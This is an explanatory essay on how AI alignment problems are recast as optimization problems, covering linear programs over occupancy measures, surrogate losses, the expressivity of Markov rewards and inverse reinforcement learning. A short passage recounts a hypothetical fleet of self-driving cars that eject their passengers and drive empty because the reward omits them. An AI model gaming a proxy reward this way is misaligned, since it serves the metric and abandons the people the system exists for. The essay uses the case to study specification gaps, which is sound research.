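# What AI alignment gains and loses when its problems are recast as standard optimization problems

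## How an alignment problem becomes an optimization problem

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system act as the people it serves intend, without harm they would object to. In practice, people use the term more loosely. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find three ideals behind it: a system that reliably does the tasks its developers set, a deployed system that does not worsen harmful social trends, and a future system that does not steer the world toward ends humans would reject. They argue that these can conflict. For example, a model that makes fewer factual errors is better at its tasks but also, if it has bad aims, better at pursuing those. None of the three ideals comes with a formula, so a researcher who wants to compute or prove something has to supply one. This is usually done by reduction, which means replacing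 the loose problem with one whose mathematics is already well understood.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) borrows a four-step sequence from safety engineering. Developers specify the properties they want, validate that those properties are desirable, design a system to meet the specification, and verify that it does. Optimization helps mostly with design and verification. Developers write the formula earlier, during specification, and they need validation to judge whether it is the right formula because a solver can't determine that.

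### The standard forms

An optimization problem has an objective, which is a number to make as large or as small as possible, and usually some constraints, which are conditions the answer must meet. For example, a delivery firm might want to maximize its profit when its van can run for only ten hours a day. If a furniture load takes two hours and earns 30 euros, and an appliance load takes three hours and earns 50, the firm maximizes 30f + 50a subject to 2f + 3a ≤ 10, where f and a are the numbers of furniture and appliance loads and can't be negative. This is a linear program (LP) because the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums, and solvers handle LPs efficiently even at large sizes. The solution is three and a third appliance loads and no furniture loads, which earns about 167 euros.

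A plan that includes a third of a load is unusable. Requiring some or all of the variables to be whole numbers gives a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). The best plan is then two loads of each kind, for 160 euros, whereas rounding the LP's answer down gives three appliance loads and only 150 euros. A person can check every case with two variables but not with hundreds, because the combinations multiply. Solvers can often handle these larger problems, but no known method is fast in the worst case.

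Linear programs are a type of convex program, in which every local optimum is also a global one. For example, placing one depot to minimize the sum of squared distances to all customers is a convex problem. The objective is shaped like a bowl, so downhill steps from any starting point lead to the bottom. With two depots and each customer using the nearer one, the problem is no longer convex, and downhill steps can end at a local optimum that is worse than the global one.

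A constraint satisfaction problem has conditions to meet but no objective to optimize. For example, the task might be to find a rota in which every shift has a driver and no driver works two shifts in a row. Any rota that meets both conditions is a solution, and there may be none.

### Planning as a linear program

These forms describe a single choice. For a system that acts repeatedly, the usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s,a). A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (Dolgov and Durfee, 2011) uses a delivery vehicle as its running example. Carrying appliances pays better than carrying furniture but wears the vehicle out. The vehicle is reliable for the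 first year, and after that it has a 10 percent chance of failing each year. The owner can pay to service it, or pay more to repair it once it breaks. A discount factor γ of 0.9 makes a reward next year worth nine-tenths of the same reward now.

Finding the best policy does not look like a linear program at first. The chance of reaching a given state after three steps involves a product of three policy probabilities, so expected reward is not a weighted sum of them. A change of variable gets around this. Instead of the policy, one solves for the occupancy measure x(s,a), the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. Liu and Li (2026), in *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, give the formula:

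x(s,a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ]

The term in braces is 1 when the system is in state s and takes action a at time t, and 0 otherwise, so this is a count of visits in which later visits weigh less. Total reward is then visits times reward, and planning becomes:

maximize Σ x(s,a) r(s,a), summed over all states and actions,

subject to Σₐ x(s′,a) = α(s′) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) x(s,a) for every state s′,

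and x(s,a) ≥ 0 for every s and a.

There is one equality for each state s′. The left side is the total number of visits to s′, across all actions. The right side counts the ways of getting there. The system either starts in s′, with probability α(s′), or arrives from a state one step earlier, which is why that term is multiplied by γ. Without these flow constraints, the solver could assign unlimited visits to the action with the highest reward. The last line rules out negative visits. Every x that meets the constraints corresponds to a policy, and dividing x(s,a) by the total for state s gives the probability of taking action a there.

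For the delivery vehicle, with each of the three states equally likely at the start, Dolgov and Durfee report about 4.9 discounted visits to "new vehicle, carry appliances", 4.8 to "older vehicle, service it" and 0.3 to "broken vehicle, repair it". These total 10 because the discount weights 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … sum to 10. The figure for the older vehicle also satisfies the flow constraint, since starting there contributes a third of a visit and arriving after a first year contributes 0.9 × 4.9, for a total of roughly 4.75. So the best policy is to carry appliances for a year, service the vehicle, and repeat.

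Policy optimization is nonconvex in the policy's parameters but linear in occupancy space (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). A cap on some expected cost adds one more linear inequality. Some extensions are harder to solve. Parmentier, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Integer programming on the junction tree polytope for influence diagrams*, write an MDP with variables that must be 0 or 1 and show that dropping this condition still leaves an optimal solution. In their more general setting, which includes decision makers who see only part of the state and do not remember the past, the condition matters and the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Dolgov and Durfee likewise need a mixed-integer program when the owner must also choose which equipment to hold under a capacity limit.

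All of this takes the reward as given, which is a problem for alignment because the reward may not capture what people want. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) describes a hypothetical fleet of self-driving cars that keeps learning after its release. The reward penalizes accidents, driving below the legal speed, and jerky motion. One day all the cars stop, and the confused passengers step out. The doors lock, and the cars drive off down the highway, smoothly and at exactly the legal speed, with no passengers to disrupt them. This behavior scores well because the reward has no term for people being able to use the service, and a better optimizer would only find it sooner. The reward is a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what people want. The missing term is a specification gap, a difference between the formal objective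 and what its designers wanted.

### Measuring how far a system has moved

Some alignment methods also need a number for how much training has changed a system's behavior. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares a probability distribution P with a reference distribution Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log( P(i) / Q(i) )

Suppose a model answered "yes" to a yes-or-no question half the time before training and 90 percent of the time afterwards. The divergence of the new behavior from the old is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and infinite if the new model sometimes gives an answer that the old one never gave. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them here gives 0.51 nats. Developers often train language models to maximize a learned reward minus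 a multiple of this divergence.

### What a good reduction guarantees

Solving a replacement problem is worthwhile only if a low error on it guarantees a low enough error on the original problem. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of sorting items into k classes by asking k yes-or-no questions of the form "is it class i?". An average error of ε on the questions implies an error of at most (k − 1)ε on the sorting. With ten classes, a 1 percent error on the questions therefore means at most a 9 percent error on the sorting. But a predictor that answers "no" to every question is wrong on only 10 percent of them, and the bound then allows a sorting error of 90 percent, the same as guessing at random.

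A worse problem is that even optimal answers to the yes-or-no questions can produce suboptimal sorting. Suppose an item belongs to one of three classes, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Each class is less likely than not, so "no" is the best answer to all three questions. The sorter then has to guess and errs two-thirds of the time, while always picking the most likely class would err 60 percent of the time. Beygelzimer and colleagues call a reduction consistent if optimal solutions to the pieces yield an optimal solution to the whole. This reduction is inconsistent, and they repair it by asking for a probability instead of a yes or no. That lets them bound the sorting's regret, which is how much worse it is than the best possible sorting.

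Two-class classification is the closest parallel to alignment, because researchers there knowingly replace the objective they care about with another one. They care about the error rate, which is the average of the zero-one loss (1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a right one). Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, point out that minimizing this loss on a sample is computationally intractable for many kinds of predictor. The loss is flat except for one jump, so a small adjustment to the predictor usually leaves it unchanged and doesn't show which direction would reduce it. Support vector machines, a standard method, minimize the hinge loss instead. If the predictor gives a score f(x) and the true label y is +1 or −1, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). On a positive example, the hinge loss is 0 for a score of 2, 0.5 for a correct but less confident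 score of 0.5, and 2 for a wrong score of −1. For predictors that are linear in their parameters, minimizing the hinge loss is a convex program.

Bartlett and colleagues provide the justification by proving that a predictor's excess error rate, measured against the best attainable, is never larger than its excess hinge loss. A predictor within 0.02 of the best hinge loss is therefore within two percentage points of the best error rate. The bound is weaker for the exponential loss, which the boosting algorithm AdaBoost uses, and an excess loss of 0.02 allows an excess error of about 20 percentage points. Some reasonable-looking losses have no useful bound. Bartlett and colleagues construct one that is convex and steadily decreasing but has a kink at zero. When the likelier label has a probability below two-thirds, the score that minimizes this loss is exactly zero, which favors neither label.

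Even the hinge result assumes that "best attainable" ranges over essentially all functions, so the theorem ignores the effect of restricting the model. The guarantee is much weaker for linear predictors. Suppose some linear predictor gets all but a fraction ν of examples right with a margin of at least M. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, a 2012 paper, shows that minimizing the hinge loss then guarantees an error of at most ν(1 + 1/M), and that no convex loss can guarantee less than half of that. For ν = 1 percent and M = 0.1, the two figures are 11 percent and 5.5 percent. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, derives bounds for restricted families of predictors, including small neural networks. Zhong also proves that common convex losses have no useful bound for some tasks, such as classification when an adversary may perturb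 the inputs.

### From classification error to human intention

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between what people really want from a system (the true objective) and the proxy it learns from. Its first example is the gap between zero-one loss and hinge loss. The proxy includes the data as well as the loss function, since a cow detector trained only on images of cows on grass may miss a cow on sand, however good its loss function. There is no gap if the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and success is decided by a sound proof checker (one that accepts only valid proofs), because the proxy and the true objective are then the same.

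Unlike classification, alignment lacks a formula for its goal. The hinge-loss theorem can relate the hinge loss to the error rate because both are formulas, even though the error rate is inconvenient to minimize. "Drive safely and comfortably" is not a formula, so it can't appear in an inequality.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua respond by splitting the intention into many specific requirements, each with its own loss, its own distribution of situations and a threshold that the average loss must not exceed. A driving system might have one requirement to imitate human drivers closely enough on ordinary roads and another to collide rarely enough in a set of hazardous situations. It passes or fails each requirement separately, so doing better than required on ordinary roads cannot make up for failing on the hazards. If the list of requirements is fixed, this is constraint satisfaction. They go further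 by treating the list as a random sample from a larger population of requirements and asking whether a system that meets the sampled ones also meets the rest. They call the framework Aligned-PAC, after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of generalizing from examples.

The results for checking a finished model are strong and need no assumptions about how the model works. Suppose we test a model on 120 fresh requirements, with 35 fresh examples of each, and scale all losses to lie between 0 and 1. By the theorem, a model that misses more than 5 percent of the population's thresholds by more than 0.1 has at most a 5 percent chance of passing all 120 tests.

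The results on training are weaker. The algorithm retrains repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the requirements that are poorly met, and then picks one of the resulting models at random for each use. This mixture provably meets every training requirement on average, provided that some single model could meet them all with slack and that every training run comes close to the best result for its weighting. For 100 requirements and a usable slack of 0.1, the theorem requires about 24,000 training runs at 95 percent confidence. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

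Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open when success on the training requirements carries over to unseen ones. They also acknowledge that every guarantee is relative to the chosen population of requirements, and that many near-duplicate requirements may still miss important aspects of the task. They argue that people find it much easier to list specific requirements than to write one all-purpose objective, which seems right, but this moves the specification gap to the choice of population rather than closing it.

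To judge a replacement of this kind, it helps to ask what the original problem was, what formal problem replaced it, what a solution guarantees and on which assumptions, and which parts of the original the formal problem leaves out. Papers usually cover the guarantees at length, with a theorem. The omissions take more work to identify, because anything missing from the formal problem is also missing from the proof. For the delivery vehicle, they include the driver, who does not appear in the states, rewards or constraints.

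## Writing a task as a reward function

The planning program in the previous section starts from a reward function that someone has already written. So does reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, stated the assumption behind this practice in 2004. His reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. If the hypothesis fails for some task, no reward function is right for it, so more careful reward design won't close the specification gap.

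In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) made this a mathematical question by asking which tasks a Markov reward can express. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the latest step (the current state, the action and perhaps the next state). This restriction is standard for practical reasons. As Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, it allows dynamic programming, which builds up the value of a long plan one step at a time.

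### Three meanings of "task"

The simplest way to define a task is to name the one policy that the system should follow. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards...* that a reward function can express any deterministic policy this way. The reward is 1 whenever the system does what the policy would do and 0 otherwise. But this definition doesn't specify how to rank the other policies. If a robot's task is to reach a flag, standing still is a failure, but walking into a fire is worse. Skalse and Abate add that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also needs to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

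Abel and colleagues therefore use three richer definitions:

- A set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the set if all the acceptable policies have the same value and every other policy has a lower one. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable policy.
- An ordering of policies, which can separate great policies from good and bad ones and may leave some pairs unranked.
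- An ordering of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. This can express "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least the halfway point within twenty".

### Solving for the reward

In the planning program, the rewards are known and the solver looks for the discounted visits. Abel and colleagues reverse this. They assume a known environment, so they can compute the visits ρ(s,a) of any given policy in advance, and the unknowns are the rewards R(s,a). The demand that one policy beat another is then a linear inequality in R. Writing ρ·R for a policy's value (the sum of ρ(s,a)R(s,a)) and g₁ for any one of the acceptable policies, the linear program is:

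maximize ε,

subject to ρ(g)·R = ρ(g₁)·R for every acceptable policy g,

and ρ(f)·R + ε ≤ ρ(g₁)·R for every neighboring unacceptable policy f.

The rewards also need bounds, such as −1 and 1, because doubling them all would double ε. A Markov reward can express the task only if the largest possible ε is positive, in which case the solver's R is one that does.

A neighbor is an unacceptable policy that differs from some acceptable one in exactly one state. With 10 states and 4 actions there are about a million deterministic policies, but each acceptable policy has at most 30 neighbors, so the program stays small. It can safely leave out the other unacceptable policies because any policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing one state's action at a time, without the value ever falling. Suppose every acceptable policy has a higher value than every neighbor. Improving an acceptable policy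 in this way never leads outside the acceptable set, because the first change to an unacceptable policy would lower the value, so some acceptable policy is optimal. If we improve any other unacceptable policy until it becomes that optimal one, we must pass through a neighbor. The original policy's value is no higher than that neighbor's, so it is lower than the value of every acceptable policy.

Similar programs handle the two kinds of ordering. All three programs run in polynomial time, meaning the work grows at most as a fixed power of the input size. The input includes the list of policies or trajectories, which can be enormous. The polynomial-time result also depends on letting rewards take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that finding a reward for a policy ordering is NP-hard if rewards can only be 0 or 1.

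Anyone who can list the acceptable policies could run one of them, so the program is more useful for testing what rewards can express than for designing rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) makes a related objection to defining goals by behavior, which is that it leaves an intelligent system little to work out beyond executing the policy it was given.

The designer also has to know the environment. Suppose a robot should press button 1 in room 1 and button 2 in room 2. In one building, button 1 keeps the robot where it is and button 2 sends it to the other room, so a robot that behaves correctly ends up staying in room 1. In another building the buttons do the opposite, and the robot ends up staying in room 2. A reward that depends only on the room can express the task in either building, but no single reward of this kind works in both. Rewarding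 the correct button press would solve this case, though Abel and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts exist for rewards that depend on actions too.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

In this example, a vehicle inspects two roads between a depot and a town. It drives out one day and back the next, and each day it takes either the coast road (C) or the hill road (H). The states are "out" and "back", and they alternate whatever the vehicle does. The owner wants every round trip to cover both roads, in either order. Of the four deterministic policies, CH (out by the coast, back by the hills) and HC are acceptable, while CC and HH are not.

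With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the "out" state gets 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + … ≈ 5.26 discounted visits and the "back" state gets 4.74. The values are:

V(CH) = 5.26 R(out,C) + 4.74 R(back,H)

V(HC) = 5.26 R(out,H) + 4.74 R(back,C)

V(CC) = 5.26 R(out,C) + 4.74 R(back,C)

V(HH) = 5.26 R(out,H) + 4.74 R(back,H)

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so V(CH) + V(HC) = V(CC) + V(HH) for any choice of rewards. CH and HC therefore cannot both beat CC and HH, because the left side would then be larger than the right. So no reward function satisfies either the strict or the looser version of the definition. The linear program gives the same result. Its constraints require V(CC) + ε and V(HH) + ε to be at most V(CH), which equals V(HC). Adding them gives 2ε ≤ 0, so ε cannot be positive. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or transition probabilities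 would not help.

The owner could give up on one of the acceptable policies and give a reward of 1 for going out by the coast and 1 for coming back by the hills. CH then earns 10 and is the best policy. But HC, which does the job equally well, earns 0, while CC earns 5.26 and HH earns 4.74. If training stops short of the optimum, this reward favors the policies that neglect a road over HC.

Abel and colleagues estimated how common such cases are by running their program on random tasks in small environments, usually with four states, three actions and two acceptable policies. They varied six features of the environment or task and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. The share of expressible sets fell as the sets grew larger and as the policies within a set became less alike, and it was higher under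 the looser definition. People don't choose their tasks at random, so these results don't measure how often real tasks are inexpressible, but they do show that the failures occur beyond a few contrived examples.

A second experiment tested whether a system can learn from a reward that the program designs. The environment was a textbook grid with a flag, a fire, and a 35 percent chance of slipping sideways on each move. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes each, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, quickly matched one of them under the designed reward. Under the usual reward of +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behavior. The speed is unsurprising because the program computed the designed reward from the acceptable policies.

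Skalse and Abate identify inexpressible tasks that are closer to what people ask of AI systems. They prove that when a task has several rewards, such as for safety, speed and cost, a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on their expected totals only if that ranking is equivalent to ranking by a fixed weighted sum of the totals. Apart from degenerate cases, a single reward therefore can't express putting safety strictly first, maximizing the worst of the three totals, or maximizing speed subject to a minimum level of safety. It generally can't express risk aversion either, such as preferring a guaranteed total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. It also can't express most requirements about what the system could do, such as always being able to return to its starting state.

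### Seventeen ways to specify an objective

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to Markov rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 formalisms, including Markov rewards. They say that one formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They consider policies that choose actions, possibly at random, based only on the current state. For all 289 ordered pairs of formalisms, they determine whether the first can express the second.

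Five of the formalisms can each express a ranking that none of the other four can. Most of these rankings are easy to illustrate with the inspection vehicle:

| Formalism | How it scores a policy | A ranking that the other four cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Park for good at one of three depots, worth 1, 2 and 3 a day, with no penalty for taking a long time to get there |
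| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a logical formula, with terms such as "always" and "eventually", comes true | At least once, go out by the coast and back by the hills, however long that takes |
| Reward machine | Expected discounted reward that can depend on a finite memory of past events | Earn 1 for each round trip that covers both roads, or 2 if it goes out by the coast |
| Regularized reinforcement learning | Expected discounted reward minus a penalty that depends on the action probabilities in each state | Make each day's choice of road as unpredictable as possible, as measured by entropy |
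| Outer nonlinear Markov reward | A function applied to the expected discounted reward | Take the coast road on at least half of the discounted days, with no credit for more |

Each formalism is unable to express certain tasks. A logical formula is either true or false, so in a deterministic environment temporal logic can't rank three deterministic policies in strict order. Events that happen only early on don't affect the long-run average. A reward machine's score changes smoothly with the policy, so it can't express a task in which a tiny daily chance of leaving for the depot is fully adequate and no chance is a failure.

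Some of the 17 formalisms can express everything these five can. One scores a policy by applying an arbitrary function to the expected totals of several rewards. For its full expressiveness, it may need one reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which is 400 rewards for 10 states and 4 actions. Another lists the ranking of all policies. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimize with current techniques. They prove the claims about expressiveness but only suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable in general, and they do not analyze how hard each one is to optimize. However, Abel and Ho list constrained and risk-sensitive objectives as more expressive than Markov reward and still compatible with dynamic programming.

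### Ways around the limit and what they cost

One reply is that the inspection task fails only because the state leaves something out. If the "back" state also records which road the vehicle took on the way out, a Markov reward can give 1 for returning by the other road. This works, but it increases the number of states from two to three and the number of deterministic policies from four to eight. Remembering the last ten choices of road could multiply the number of states by 1,024. The designer also has to know in advance which parts of the past matter.

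A reward machine instead keeps the memory in the reward, using a small automaton that changes state when certain events occur and gives rewards according to its state. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives the example of an office robot that receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing three errands in the right order. The environment needs a labeling function to identify the relevant events, so someone must build a detector for each event, and an error in a detector becomes an error in the objective. If nobody knows the right machine, a system can try to learn it from recorded behavior. In *FORM* (2025), the number of candidate rules grows quadratically with the number of machine states, and going from 5 states to 10 multiplies it by six.

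The reward for each step can be the amount by which that step improves the whole history so far. Bowling and colleagues point out that this works for any preferences that an expected utility can represent, but generally requires complete memory of the history. A system with bounded memory may be unable to compute it.

Another option is to use several rewards, each with a minimum total. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solves the two-state task with two rewards. In the road example, the first reward gives 1 for each use of the hill road and must total at least 2. The second gives −1 for each use and must total at least −8. CC fails because it scores 0 on the first, HH fails because it scores −10 on the second, and CH and HC pass both. Miura proves that this approach can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from any set of unacceptable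 ones, provided that no acceptable policy has the same discounted visits as an unacceptable one. The proof may use as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies, though fewer often suffice, and it gives no algorithm for finding them.

The approach also accepts unintended randomized policies. A vehicle that tosses a coin every day scores 5 and −5, which passes both tests, although it uses the same road both ways on half of its trips. Adding more rewards can't exclude it, because its discounted visits are exactly the average of those of CH and HC, so it meets any minimum score that both of them meet.

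Bowling and colleagues respond to the whole problem by working out which goals the reward hypothesis is true of. They describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories and require it to satisfy five axioms. The first four are the classical conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern for representing preferences by expected utility:

- Completeness: any two distributions are comparable, even if the verdict is indifference.
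- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then mixing both with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change that.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth axiom requires that adding the same first step to two possible futures multiply the strength of the preference between them by a number from 0 to 1, which may depend on that step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, represents it. They have also formalized the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

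The inspection task breaks the fifth axiom. The hills are the better way back after a trip out by the coast, and the coast is better after a trip out by the hills. The preference therefore reverses with the route out, and multiplying a preference by a number from 0 to 1 can weaken or erase it but can't reverse it. This violation is harmless, because the owner's wish isn't irrational and a larger state removes the problem.

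Breaking independence is more serious because the wish itself is then in dispute. Suppose the owner wants to earn as much as possible while keeping the chance of an accident at or below 1 percent. A cautious plan earns 50 with no risk. A bold plan earns 100 with a 2 percent risk, so the owner rejects it. Tossing a coin between the two plans earns 75 on average with a 1 percent risk, which is within the limit, so the owner prefers the coin toss to the cautious plan. This violates independence, which requires an owner who prefers the cautious plan to the bold one to also prefer it to a coin toss between them. Enlarging the state doesn't help, since the limit applies to a probability and not to anything that happens on a particular trip.

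Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that if preferences ought to satisfy independence and continuity, formalisms that can express violations of these axioms may add little. On that view, the owner should replace the limit on accidents with a penalty, which a reward function can express. But a penalty guarantees the limit only if someone sets it correctly for the particular environment, so an owner who cares about the limit itself has a reason to keep it as a separate constraint.

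## Inferring what people value from their behaviour

Most people could not write a reward function for how they drive, but their driving carries information about what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to use that information by running reinforcement learning in reverse, from behavior to reward. It turns the loose problem of finding out what someone values into the precise problem of finding a reward R for which the observed policy is optimal.

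How accurate an inferred reward must be depends on its use. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes imitation from preference elicitation. A wrong reward is harmless in imitation if it still helps a machine copy the expert, but preference elicitation has to recover the person's own reward. A system that acts for people in situations they have never faced needs their actual preferences.

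### A linear program for rewards

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) introduced the formal problem. In the simplest case, the environment is known, the whole policy π is visible, and the reward depends only on the state. Let V(s) be the expected discounted reward from state s onwards if the person keeps following π. As in the previous section's linear programs for finding a reward, comparisons between such values are linear in R, and it is enough to check changes of action in one state at a time. That gives one inequality for each state and each alternative action. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the resulting program. In the notation used so far, it is:

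maximize Σₛ minₐ G(s,a) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|,

subject to G(s,a) ≥ 0 for every state s and every action a other than π(s),

and |R(s)| ≤ R_max for every state s,

where G(s,a) = Σ [p(s′|s,π(s)) − p(s′|s,a)] V(s′), summed over next states s′.

G(s,a) is the margin by which the observed action beats action a in state s. The objective sums the margin over the next-best action in each state and subtracts a penalty that favors rewards with many zeros. Adding a few variables makes the minimum over actions and the absolute values in the penalty linear, so this is a linear program.

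Suppose a driver can spend each day in town (T) or at a depot (D), and always chooses town. With a discount factor of 0.9, V(T) = 10R(T) and V(D) = R(D) + 9R(T). The margin in both states is V(T) − V(D), which simplifies to R(T) − R(D), so the constraints require only that R(T) ≥ R(D). If R_max and λ are both 1, the solver returns R(T) = 1 and R(D) = −1.

The zero reward also satisfies the constraints, since every margin is then 0, and so does any other constant reward. These solutions are useless because they make every policy optimal, including those the driver would hate. The margin objective is meant to steer the solver away from them, and Ng and Russell present it as a natural heuristic. It can still fail. In this example, when λ is above 2, the penalty outweighs the margins and the solver returns zero. Komanduru and Honorio instead require every margin to be at least 1, which rules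 out the zero reward, and minimize the sum of the absolute rewards. But R(T) = 1 with R(D) = 0 and R(T) = 0.5 with R(D) = −0.5 are then equally good answers.

The choice between these rewards matters when circumstances change. Suppose the town introduces a toll of 0.5 a day. If the town is worth 1 to the driver and the depot −1, the driver should pay the toll, but if the depot is worth 0.9, the driver should go there instead. Both rewards perfectly fit the behaviour observed before the toll, and the solver picks the one with the larger gap only because its objective favours larger gaps.

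### Maximum entropy

Real drivers are also inconsistent. Someone who sometimes takes the slower of two routes is optimal only for a reward that values the routes equally, so an optimality model would have to treat the time difference as irrelevant. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the requirement that the behavior be optimal. They describe each path ζ by a list of features f(ζ), such as miles of highway and number of left turns, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum θ·f(ζ). They then look for a probability distribution over paths:

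maximize −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ),

subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1,

where f̃ is the average feature list of the observed paths. The objective is the entropy of the distribution, so the program picks the least committed distribution that matches the data on average. For a deterministic environment this is a convex program, and its solution has the form

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The weights θ are the Lagrange multipliers, or prices, on the matching constraints, and they are also the weights that make the observed paths most likely. To find them, a solver raises the weight of any feature that the model's paths contain too little of and lowers it for any they contain too much of.

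Suppose a driver takes the faster of two routes 80 percent of the time, and it saves ten minutes. The odds are 4 to 1, so exp(10θ) = 4, and the weight θ on each minute saved is about 0.14. A weight of zero is no longer a solution, because it would predict an even split. The entropy method gives a single distribution where the LP leaves a large set of rewards, and it can learn from imperfect behaviour. But it assumes that how often people choose something measures how strongly they prefer it.

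Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They fitted weights for 22 road and turn features on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4 percent for a model that always picks the fastest route and 77.7 percent for the best earlier IRL method. The gains are modest, and the scores measure only how well the method predicts routes. Two sets of weights that predict the same routes would score the same, even if only one reflected what the drivers cared about.

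The convexity result also depends on actions having deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are random, the exact distribution is generally intractable, so Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behavior.

### Demonstrations and comparisons in one program

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback*, return to linear programming and keep the whole set of rewards that fit. They start from the planning program over discounted visits x(s,a). Every linear program has a companion, its dual, and here the dual's variables are state values v(s). A demonstrator with visits x is optimal for reward r exactly when some v satisfies

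v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every s and a,

and Σ α(s) v(s) = Σ x(s,a) r(s,a).

The first line requires v to be at least what any action could earn, and the second requires the demonstrator to earn all of it. Both conditions are linear in r and v together, so the rewards that fit form a convex set with flat sides. Kim and colleagues loosen both conditions slightly because x and p have to be estimated from recorded trajectories.

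People can also compare two trajectories and say which they prefer. Each answer adds another linear inequality, which limits the rejected trajectory's reward to at most a tolerance ε above the preferred one's. Unlike the usual statistical methods, this doesn't need a formula for how people make mistakes.

One of the two guarantees covers demonstrations. With high probability, the demonstrator is nearly optimal under every reward in the estimated set, compared with policies that do not stray too far from the recorded behavior. The main error term shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories, so halving it takes four times as many trajectories. The theorem does not guarantee that a system trained on the reward will behave like the demonstrator, and a reward of zero everywhere satisfies it perfectly. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the reward in the set that best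 separates the demonstrator from a policy acting at random.

For comparisons, the theorem bounds how often a reward that fits the recorded answers will contradict a new answer by ε or more. With 1,000 comparisons and 95 percent confidence, the bound is about 4 percent. This bound holds for a reward chosen before anyone collects the comparisons. A reward fitted to them needs a larger bound, because when there are more state-action pairs than comparisons, some reward can usually reproduce every answer, even random ones.

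In simulations with ten states and two actions, the linear programs usually recovered better behavior than statistical methods did, and combining demonstrations with comparisons helped further. The comparison test favored the linear program, though, because the simulated evaluator always preferred the trajectory with the higher reward, while the statistical method assumes noisy answers.

### How much the behavior leaves open

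A reward is identifiable if the available data could in principle single it out. Decision-making doesn't require complete identifiability, as long as all the rewards that fit the data rank policies in the same way. For example, doubling all rewards changes no decision.

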